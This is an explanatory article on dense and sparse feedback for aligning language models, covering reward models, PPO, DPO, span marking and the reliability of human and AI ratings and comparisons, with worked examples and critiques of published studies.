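# Dense and sparse feedback from humans and AI for aligning language models: cost, signal quality and sample efficiency

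## What makes feedback dense or sparse?

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a vast body of web text, which makes it good at extending a document but rather poor at answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about senators, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

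Much of that further training uses feedback, meaning judgements by people or other programs of text that the model has produced. Sparse feedback is one judgement for a whole response, such as a rating, a pass or fail, or a preference for that response over another. Dense feedback consists of several judgements within one response, attached to reasoning steps, sentences, phrases or single words. A single judgement of a long response doesn't show which parts were responsible for it, and working that out is called the credit assignment problem. Dense feedback partly solves this problem by judging the parts directly, but it takes more labelling effort or computation.

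### Writing as a chain of decisions

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the step until it draws a special end marker.

Researchers describe this loop in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) defines the pieces: the state is all the text so far, an action is the choice of one token, and the transition to the next state simply glues the token on the end. The rule for choosing actions is the policy, which here is the language model itself. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

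$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A coarser description of the same process treats the entire response as one action. The model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score, and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem. It fits the way people usually give feedback, but *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that treating the response as the smallest unit rules out feedback on the choice of individual tokens. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) likens the difference between whole-response and token rewards to that between sparse and dense rewards.

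### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its best-known early version, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 hired contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine sampled responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 on 31,000 further prompts to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. These last prompts had no human labels, so any errors in the reward model, whether from the contractors' rankings or from the fitting, directly affected training.

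A ranking says which response is better and nothing about by how much, so the reward model needs some bridge from orderings to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r$ and supposes that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

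Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices probable, by minimising, for each pair of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model already scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point below, the loss is about 1.31 and the correction is larger. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

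In the most common design, as Lambert describes it, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number at the last token. The model has processed every word of the response by then, but it gives only one score for the whole response.

This three-step recipe is now part of a longer sequence. According to Lambert, by 2026 developers also run large amounts of reinforcement learning using automatic checks of mathematics and code, and several labs finish with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token of the student's own output.

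### Two ways to update the policy

With a reward model in hand, the aim is to raise the expected score without letting the policy wander too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text roughly like its training data.

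Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for this. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. Its central formula is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the outcome was after that token than expected before it. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. Clipping keeps each update small. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage is 20% more probable than when it was sampled, raising its probability further does not increase the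 objective.

PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come from any point in the text. Even when the reward is sparse, with a single score at the end of the response, these predictions can give different tokens different advantages. But the value model has to learn them from the same end-of-response scores.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best policy for the objective above has a closed form, which makes it possible to write the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting that into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

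$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO update makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a larger effect for pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so its feedback is as sparse as in the original recipe. However, each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and some researchers treat each token's term as a reward for that token.

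### Where the reward enters

Standard RLHF can use the token-by-token description and still be sparse. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, write the usual arrangement as

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is zero at every token except the last. Implementations usually add a KL penalty at each token, but this penalty measures only drift from the starting model, not the quality of the output.

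In their own system Wu and colleagues cut the response into segments and pay out at the end of each. With $K$ reward models, one per kind of error, the reward at token $t$ becomes

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals one when token $t$ ends segment $j$ for reward model $k$, and zero otherwise. $L_k$ is the number of segments that reward model $k$ scores, $w_k$ is its weight, and $s_t$ is the text so far. PPO can use this reward without modification because its advantage formula already includes a reward at every step.

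Suppose a user asks for a short history of the Eiffel Tower, and the model replies with six sentences of 20 tokens each, 120 in all. Every sentence is true except the fourth (tokens 61 to 80), which gives the opening year as 1899 instead of 1889. The wrong year is at token 70.

| Feedback | What it records about this answer | Where the reward usually lands |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Another answer is better (or worse) than this one | Token 120 |
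| Rating | 5 out of 7 | Token 120 |
| Span mark | "Incorrect fact", tokens 61 to 80 | Token 80 |
| Sentence labels | True, true, true, false, true, true | Tokens 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 |
| Token scores | 120 numbers, strongly negative at token 70 and near zero elsewhere | Every token |

When comparing two answers, a labeller could well prefer the one with the wrong date if the other is dull or badly organised, and training would then make the wrong date slightly more likely. The rating of 5 might reflect the date, the style, or the labeller's habit of never giving a 7.

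The timing of the reward affects how PPO assigns blame to tokens. In a simple example without a KL penalty, each true sentence earns +1 and the false one −1, for a total of 4. An inexperienced value model predicts that all six sentences will be true, so the total is 2 lower than predicted whether the reward is sparse or dense. PPO commonly spreads this shortfall backwards over earlier tokens, shrinking it by a constant factor at each step, here 0.95. If the whole reward arrives at token 120, the wrong year gets an advantage of about −0.15, while the last token of the sixth sentence, which is true, gets −2. If the reward arrives sentence by sentence, the wrong year gets about −1.2 and the fifth and sixth sentences get no blame, though the third sentence still gets some.

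A better value model would narrow the gap, because its forecast would drop as soon as the false date appeared. The advantage of dense reward therefore depends partly on how good the value model is, and this example assumes a bad one.

### Four choices that often travel together

"Dense" and "sparse" properly describe position, the place in the response that a judgement attaches to. A judgement can attach to the whole response, a sentence, a reasoning step or a token. The natural unit is larger for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools. A single score may cover a whole episode of actions, and a judgement on each tool call counts as dense.

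Feedback can cover many criteria without showing which part of the text each judgement refers to. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors give each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answer eleven yes-or-no questions, including whether it contained invented facts or gave harmful advice. None of these twelve judgements was tied to a place in the text. A contractor filling in this form for the Eiffel Tower answer would record that something was false, but not which sentence.

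Feedback also varies in form. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, sorts it into orderings, scores and language, which includes edits and comments. Scores can express strength of preference, which orderings cannot, but people use scales inconsistently. Some forms also indicate position. An editor who changes 1899 to 1889 shows where the error is without marking a span. A comment that "the opening date is wrong" also locates the error for a reader, but the comment still has to be matched to the tokens.

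The remaining choice is the source of the feedback, which can be a person, an AI judge, or an automatic check such as running a program against its tests. When an AI judge supplies the preferences, the method is called RLAIF. Any of these sources can give sparse or dense feedback. An AI judge can give one verdict on a whole answer or assess it line by line, and a test suite often returns only pass or fail. Judging each sentence is tedious for people but easy to request from a model, so experiments with denser feedback often change the source too, which makes it hard to tell which change caused any improvement.

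Wu and colleagues ran one experiment that avoids this problem and one that only partly does. To reduce toxic output, they used the same toxicity classifier in both arms and changed only the position of the feedback, scoring either the finished text or the text after each sentence. For long answers to factual questions, they compared span marks in three error categories with plain preferences. The same group of workers supplied both, which holds the source fixed, but position, criteria and form all changed together, so a better result is evidence for the combination of changes.

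### A dense reward without dense labels

A reward can be dense without dense human labels. In the toxicity experiment, each sentence received a reward, although nobody had labelled the individual sentences of these outputs. The reward was the classifier's toxicity score for the text before the sentence minus its score for the text including it. These rewards add up to the change in toxicity from the start of the response to the end, so the procedure spreads a whole-text score over the sentences and adds no new human judgement.

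Outcome reward models, which predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, are also hard to classify as dense or sparse. They output a probability at every token, but Lambert explains that their training copies one label, correct or incorrect, onto all the tokens of a solution. A sound first step in a failed solution is therefore labeled "incorrect". A process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, learns from labels for individual steps.

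Rewards computed from sparse labels are cheap, but they miss whatever the labels missed and can add errors of their own. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, warns that a reward model trained only on complete responses may misjudge fragments. He proposes scoring full responses and dividing each score among the response's parts using a rule from game theory.

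Dense feedback can also be made sparse. According to the 2026 survey, training pipelines often reduce critiques and step-by-step labels to a single score or preference. For example, a labeller might mark the fourth sentence of the Eiffel Tower answer as false, and a developer might then fold that mark into an overall rating of 5. The reward would then fall on token 120, even though the original label was dense.

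## How much does a judgement of a whole response tell a model?

How much a model can learn from a rating of 5 depends on whether other labellers would give the same rating and whether the answer would beat one rated 4 in a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested both kinds of consistency and found that neither was especially strong.

### Rating and comparing the same answers

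Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time, wrote five short responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the AI judge, gave 24,600 ratings from 1 to 7, rating one response at a time, and made 46,500 comparisons between pairs of responses. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order.

For the human part, 13 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 1,000 responses, and a different 13 compared the same responses in 500 pairs. Workers comparing responses could choose "equal" but were asked to do so sparingly. Four workers judged each response and each pair.

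To measure agreement on comparisons, the team checked the majority verdict of three workers against the fourth worker's verdict. A match earned full credit, and a tie in just one of the two verdicts earned half. The fourth worker scored 62.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60.5%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because half credit for ties also raises the score expected from guessing. Two unrelated sets of verdicts, each with as many ties as the workers' majority (31% of pairs), would score about 55%. GPT-3.5-Turbo called more ties, so its chance score is closer to 57%.

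Agreement can be higher than this. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students researching computer science compared 300 pairs of responses and agreed almost 80% of the time. However, they had similar backgrounds, and the two responses in each pair came from different models, which may have made the differences easier to see.

### Do ratings and comparisons disagree 60% of the time?

*Peering Through Preferences* reports in its abstract that ratings and comparisons disagree 60% of the time, for both people and AI. The researchers turned each pair of ratings into a preference for the higher-rated response, or a tie if the ratings were equal, and checked whether it matched the direct comparison of the same two responses.

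| Ratings and comparison of the same pair | Humans (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gave a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The 60% is the sum of the last two rows, and most of it comes from the middle row. Ties in ratings were common because about 80% of responses were rated above 4, which left only three possible scores for them. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ties in comparisons were all cases where its choice changed when the order of the responses was swapped. A tie under one method and a winner under the other isn't much of a contradiction, since a labeller can give two responses a 5 and still slightly prefer one.

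A stricter test looks only at pairs where both methods picked a winner, and asks how often they picked opposite ones. For the human labels this gives

$$\frac{7.8 + 6.4}{13.1 + 14.2 + 7.8 + 6.4} = \frac{14.2}{41.5} \approx 34\%$$

and for GPT-3.5-Turbo

$$\frac{4.5 + 4.4}{7.4 + 6.9 + 4.5 + 4.4} = \frac{8.9}{23.2} \approx 38\%$$

That is still a lot, given that two unrelated methods would pick opposite winners half the time.

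But different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of the human disagreement would have arisen even if everyone had done the same task. Under the half-credit score, human ratings and comparisons agree 63% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), almost the same as the 62.7% agreement between one worker and three others who were all making comparisons. This suggests that much of the human disagreement could be ordinary disagreement between workers, though the check is rough because the 63% compares two group verdicts, which should be steadier than one person's. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks itself, so a change of judge can't explain its 38%.

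The human ratings within a pair were also closer on average when the two methods picked opposite winners (1.28 points apart) than when they picked the same winner (1.58 points apart).

The workers' written explanations suggest that the task also changes what people look at. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people and set rules on length and wording. Both of Alpaca's answers broke the rules. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the second answer, and one of the two liked that it made the task a riddle and found the first answer boring. People who rated the second answer on its own gave it a 1 or a 2 for breaking the rules, while the first answer got 4s and a 5. The abstract describes roughly the opposite pattern, in which raters favour denser answers and comparers favour accuracy, so there may be no general rule about which way the criteria shift.

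### The winner depended on how people judged

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the choice of feedback affects the final output. They had too few human labels to train on, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. This method, called best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, so it tests the reward models and not reinforcement learning.

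People then judged the chosen answer against one from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, with a tie counting as half a win. In one round they compared the two answers directly, and in the other they rated each answer separately and the higher-rated answer won.

| How the answer was chosen | Win rate, people comparing | Gain over base, people comparing | Gain over base, people rating |
|---|---|---|---|
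| At random (base model) | 33.9% | | |
| Reward model from ratings | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model from comparisons | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons did much better than the one trained on ratings when evaluators compared answers, but slightly worse when they rated answers individually. This is probably because each reward model learned to favour the qualities that people notice in its own task. Someone comparing two answers notices how they differ, so a reward model trained on comparisons learns to pick answers that stand out next to another one. Someone rating a single answer can judge it only against the instruction, and may care about different qualities.

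The human evidence for a reversal is weak. With 553 instructions, the margin of error on a win rate is about 4 points either way, far more than the 0.7-point gap between the two methods under rating. More plausibly, the 5.9-point lead under comparison shrank under rating. Part of that shrinkage may come from the scoring method, which counts equal ratings as half a win for each side and so pulls every win rate towards 50%.

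A repeat of the experiment with a different reward model, RoBERTa-Large, and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator gives better evidence. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers, the ratings version had the higher win rate, 47.7% to 42.0%. When it compared them, the comparisons version had the higher win rate, 47.3% to 43.9%. The pattern held when the team converted the ratings into preferences and trained both reward models with the same loss, which suggests that the labels caused it, not the training formula.

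These results mean that a win rate partly measures how closely the evaluation resembles the training feedback, so a developer who both trains and evaluates with comparisons will get a result that makes the model look better than it is. They don't settle which format is better value for money, because the comparisons cost $600 to collect and the ratings $150.

### The same people doing both

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same annotators rate responses and compare them, so a change of annotators can't explain differences between the two kinds of feedback. The annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities, then chose between the responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie.

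Here preferences closely tracked the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. Some of that consistency must come from collecting both in one sitting, since an annotator who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons can capture differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

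The two formats worked about equally well as training data. The team trained reward models on matched data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the model has to identify the better response. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and models trained only on comparisons scored between 91.5% and 92.7%, depending on the loss. Training on ratings first and comparisons afterwards gave up to 93.7%, or 94.1% with an extra step. These gaps are weak evidence that one format is better. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a larger dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, they stopped using RewardBench, partly because top models had passed 95% and partly because formatting revealed some of the right answers.

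### Do comparisons carry most of the information?

The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* uses the same HelpSteer3 data to make a stronger claim for comparisons. It splits an annotator's feedback on a pair of responses into the preferred response, a score and a written explanation, and examines how well these predict the majority preference for that pair. It concludes that the preference alone provides most of the information, and that scores and explanations add only a modest amount.

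The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y;P) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid P)$$

Here $Y$ is the majority preference, $P$ is one annotator's preference, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If both responses are equally likely to win the vote, $H(Y)$ is one bit. The survey estimates the remaining uncertainty from the errors of a simple classifier that predicts $Y$. It then adds the score and the explanation to the classifier's inputs in turn and measures how much each improves the prediction.

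The problem is that the annotator's own preference counts toward the majority. If three annotators tossed coins instead of reading the responses, each would still be in the majority 75% of the time, because she would be outvoted only when both of the others disagreed with her. Her vote would therefore remove $1 - H(0.25) \approx 0.19$ of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the majority, even though it contains no information about the responses.

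At the other extreme, if all three annotators always agree, one vote gives the full bit, and a score or an explanation can add nothing to it. The HelpSteer3 data are closer to this extreme because Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations per pair that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart.

The scores aren't an independent measure either. HelpSteer3 annotators chose a single number from −3 to +3, and its sign gives the preference while its size gives the strength. Once the classifier has the sign, the score can add only the strength, which is less useful for predicting which response won the vote. So the analysis doesn't test comparisons against separate ratings of each response, and it favours the preference because the vote being predicted includes the annotator's own. A fairer version would predict only the other annotators' choices. It would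 be better still to train models on each kind of feedback and see which models improve more.

The survey's conclusion is narrower than its headline result might suggest, because it accepts that an error in a chain of reasoning, or a stylistic demand, needs richer feedback than a preference. It also reports that the written explanations carry 0.89 bits of information about how strongly an annotator preferred a response, beyond the direction of the preference. This fell to almost zero when the researchers shuffled the explanations between annotators. Some of the 0.89 bits may only restate the strength of the preference, because an explanation can say that one response is "slightly better".

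### Careless errors and different values

A majority vote is a sensible target if the minority made mistakes, but a poor one if they wanted something else. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same gap in reward in both cases. If 60% of labellers prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, whether the other 40% weren't paying attention or actually prefer B.

Published agreement figures don't help much, because teams often calculate them after removing disagreements. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw agreement was 0.489 on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those annotations differed widely, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs with no clear overall preference raised it to 0.878. This filtering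 probably makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes pairs on which people may have had good reasons to differ.

Asking people to repeat a comparison can reveal error in their judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between chatbot responses to their own past queries, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and a second answer of "about the same" also counted as a change. But people's values presumably don't shift much in three days, so a good part of the apparent disagreement between labellers may come from each labeller's own inconsistency.

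Some of this seems to come from people having no settled opinion, rather than from carelessness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM, a large preference dataset, where one person had scored an identical response at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no real opinion to report. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, people seemed to form an opinion on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who perhaps saw it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one like a real but unsettled view. The researchers classified the cases themselves and had picked them for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't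 carry over to ordinary labels.

Inconsistent labels may not cancel out, and they matter more if they don't. Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. The more consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points higher out of 100, and removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, someone who scores nearly everything at 100 will also look very consistent, which could explain these differences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

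Bad labels can also be hard to notice. In the *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) experiments, annotators didn't notice that researchers had swapped their preferences, and the usual reward model metrics didn't reveal the resulting label problems.

Evidence of real differences in values is harder to find. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner hides legitimate differences in outlook. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957 (for the Federation of Malaya) or 1963 (when Malaysia was formed).

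However, participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. So the 79% shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that the answers appeal to different groups. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, since some participants defended the losing answers on local or cultural grounds. A forced comparison would still have recorded a winner in these cases, and a reward model would have learned that one acceptable answer is better than another.

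*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines subjective disagreement narrowly. It separates such disagreement from logical errors in the labels, and includes only differences that don't change which response ranks higher. For example, two annotators may both call the first response good, while one calls the second normal and the other calls it bad. This definition is convenient for training, but it doesn't clearly cover two people who consistently prefer opposite answers.

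Finding such people takes repeated judgements from several annotators. If Anna picks the short answer both times and Ben picks the long one both times, carelessness is probably not the reason, but they could still be interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and both can apply their own reading consistently. A clearer question would fix that, but if the annotators' values really differ, the developer has to decide whose preference the model should follow. Repeating even a small share of the items would help to separate these cases, but most widely used preference datasets have few repeats or none.

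## What do people add by marking or correcting parts of a response?

A labeller who prefers one response to another has usually noticed something specific, such as a wrong date or an off-topic paragraph, but a comparison records only her choice. She could also mark the passage, correct it, or comment on it, and any of these carries more information than the choice alone. This feedback must still be converted into a training signal, and the methods differ mostly in how they do that.

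### Turning marks into rewards

Wu and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on marked spans in 2023, using models that are now long out of date. Their toxicity experiment changed only the position of the reward. It used GPT-2 as the policy and Perspective, which scores toxicity from 0 to 1, as the classifier. GPT-2 wrote four continuations per prompt, and the most toxic of the four averaged 0.192 before training. Training with one reward for the finished text lowered this average to 0.130, while training with a reward after each sentence lowered it to 0.081. The sentence rewards also reduced fluency less.

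The same classifier supplied the reward and the final score, so the result shows that PPO lowers a classifier's toxicity score further when the reward arrives sentence by sentence, but not that readers would find the text less toxic. Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps, which is an improvement in sample efficiency per generated response. The experiment couldn't measure efficiency per human label, because nobody labelled these outputs.

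In the second experiment, a small model, T5-large, answered ambiguous factual questions using Wikipedia passages, and 15 human workers who had passed a qualification test marked the errors. Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they mostly agreed on which sentence, or part of a sentence, contained an error. Wu and colleagues therefore applied each mark to the whole sentence or part of a sentence, and trained a separate reward model for each type of error.

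| Type of error | Unit judged | Agreement between two workers | Reward model's accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% | 70.9% | 50% |
| None (overall preference) | Whole response | | 57.2% | 50% |

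Missing information has no place in the text to mark, so one of the three "fine-grained" rewards is actually sparse.

The relevance and fact models each give +1 to a unit they classify as error-free and −1 to one they classify as faulty. The combined formula weights relevance at 0.3, facts at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3. Suppose the six sentences about the Eiffel Tower are all relevant and contain no commas, and the reward models classify them correctly. Each true sentence receives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the sentence with the wrong opening year receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The completeness reward is added at the end of the response.

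Each additional true and relevant sentence earns another 0.8, which could encourage padding. In practice the answers grew only slightly, from about 97 to 102 words on average, because the rewards counteract each other. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers averaged 179 words and the model copied large parts of the passages. When they removed the fact reward, the model answered without consulting the passages and made things up. Whoever designs the error categories therefore has to include everything that matters, because the model will neglect anything left out.

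### Are specific errors easier to learn than overall quality?

The four accuracies are for different tasks, although Wu and colleagues take the gap between the preference model's 57.2% and the others as support for the idea that overall quality is harder to judge than a specific error. About 68% of the sentences in the fact model's training data had no error, so a model that always answered "no error" would score about 68% if the test sentences were similar. The fact model scores 10 points above that baseline, compared with the preference model's 7-point margin over random guessing.

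Only the completeness model does the same task as the preference model, picking the better of two responses, and its 70.9% is clearly higher. But a program labeled its pairs. Workers had rewritten each faulty answer to fix the errors, and the program ranked other answers by how well they covered the same passage sentences as the rewrite. A mechanical rule like this should be easier for a reward model to learn than the opinions of 15 people, so the gap supports the idea less strongly than it seems to.

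### A narrow lead in overall quality

The final test compared answers from two versions of the model, one trained on marks and the other on preferences. Workers found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in the answers from the version trained on marks. Its answers were also more complete in 39 of 200 examples (19.5%) and less complete in 19 (9.5%). If the two versions were equally complete, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

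The difference in overall quality, however, could be due to chance. The version trained on marks won 61 comparisons (30.5%), lost 49 (24.5%) and tied the rest. By a sign test, if wins and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. If the true rates were 30.5% and 24.5%, the test would need roughly 1,200 examples to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

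A draw is still a respectable result for the version trained on marks, because the evaluators compared whole answers, which is also how the preference data was collected. Bansal and colleagues found that a reward model tends to do best when the evaluation resembles its training. By the same logic, the version trained on marks had an advantage when workers counted marked errors.

### Six minutes for one answer or for four

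Wu and colleagues also argue that fine-grained feedback costs no more than preferences. Marking and comparing answers each took a worker about 6 minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average, or $16.50 an hour. But in those 6 minutes a worker either marked one answer or compared four, which gives six pairs. Marking therefore took about four times as long per answer.

The marking job also included rewriting the answer and finding the passage sentences it had missed, so marking alone would take less than 6 minutes. The experiment was fair for a developer with a fixed budget, since both versions used the same number of questions and about the same paid time. But the more general claim that a person can mark an answer as quickly as she can judge it does not hold. Writing a full answer from scratch takes longer than marking or judging one, about 15 minutes by the estimate that Wu and colleagues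 cite.

These times and prices come from one task with supplied passages and answers of around 100 words. Workers could also refer to a human-written answer, which probably made errors easier to find. Labeling the steps of a mathematical solution requires workers with different skills.

### Using marks as instructions for a rewrite

Wu and colleagues counted a sentence as free of errors if nobody had marked it. This is reasonable when workers are told to mark every error, but riskier when people mark only what stands out to them. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) uses marks in a way that avoids this assumption.

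Four annotators read pairs of long responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to difficult questions about a document. They highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list (such as "it's too wordy"), and chose the better response. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per response.

Llama then revised its own response, fixing the disliked spans one at a time from left to right. Five disliked spans produce a chain of six versions, and each neighbouring pair becomes a training example in which the later version is preferred. An unmarked flaw stays in both versions of a pair, so the pair adds no reward for it.

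DPO can have trouble with such pairs because they are nearly identical. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so the loss can fall even when both responses become less probable. CH-Wang and colleagues saw some DPO runs collapse on the single-fix pairs and used a variant designed for similar responses.

They then ranked the trained models using Elo, the chess rating system. People judged 263 pairs of answers to 40 new prompts, and GPT-4 judged a larger set.

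| Training data | Pairs | Elo, people judging | Elo, GPT-4 judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Response before and after its first fix | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original response and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| A sample of single fixes | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All single fixes | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

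The lead of 169 points over ordinary comparisons corresponds to a win rate of about 73%. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or win rates of about 51% to 81%, so the human judgements only just rule out a tie. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead is 253 points and the interval is much narrower.

CH-Wang and colleagues also report that the full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses, against 419 for a plain comparison. It produces an average of 10.4 training pairs (the comparison itself plus 4.7 fixes for each response), so they call it more than nine times faster per training pair. But the extra pairs added very little. Training on all 1,303 single fixes scored only 14 points higher than training on a sample of 277, well within the margin of error. The number of pairs is a poor guide to improvement per dollar, which is what a developer cares about.

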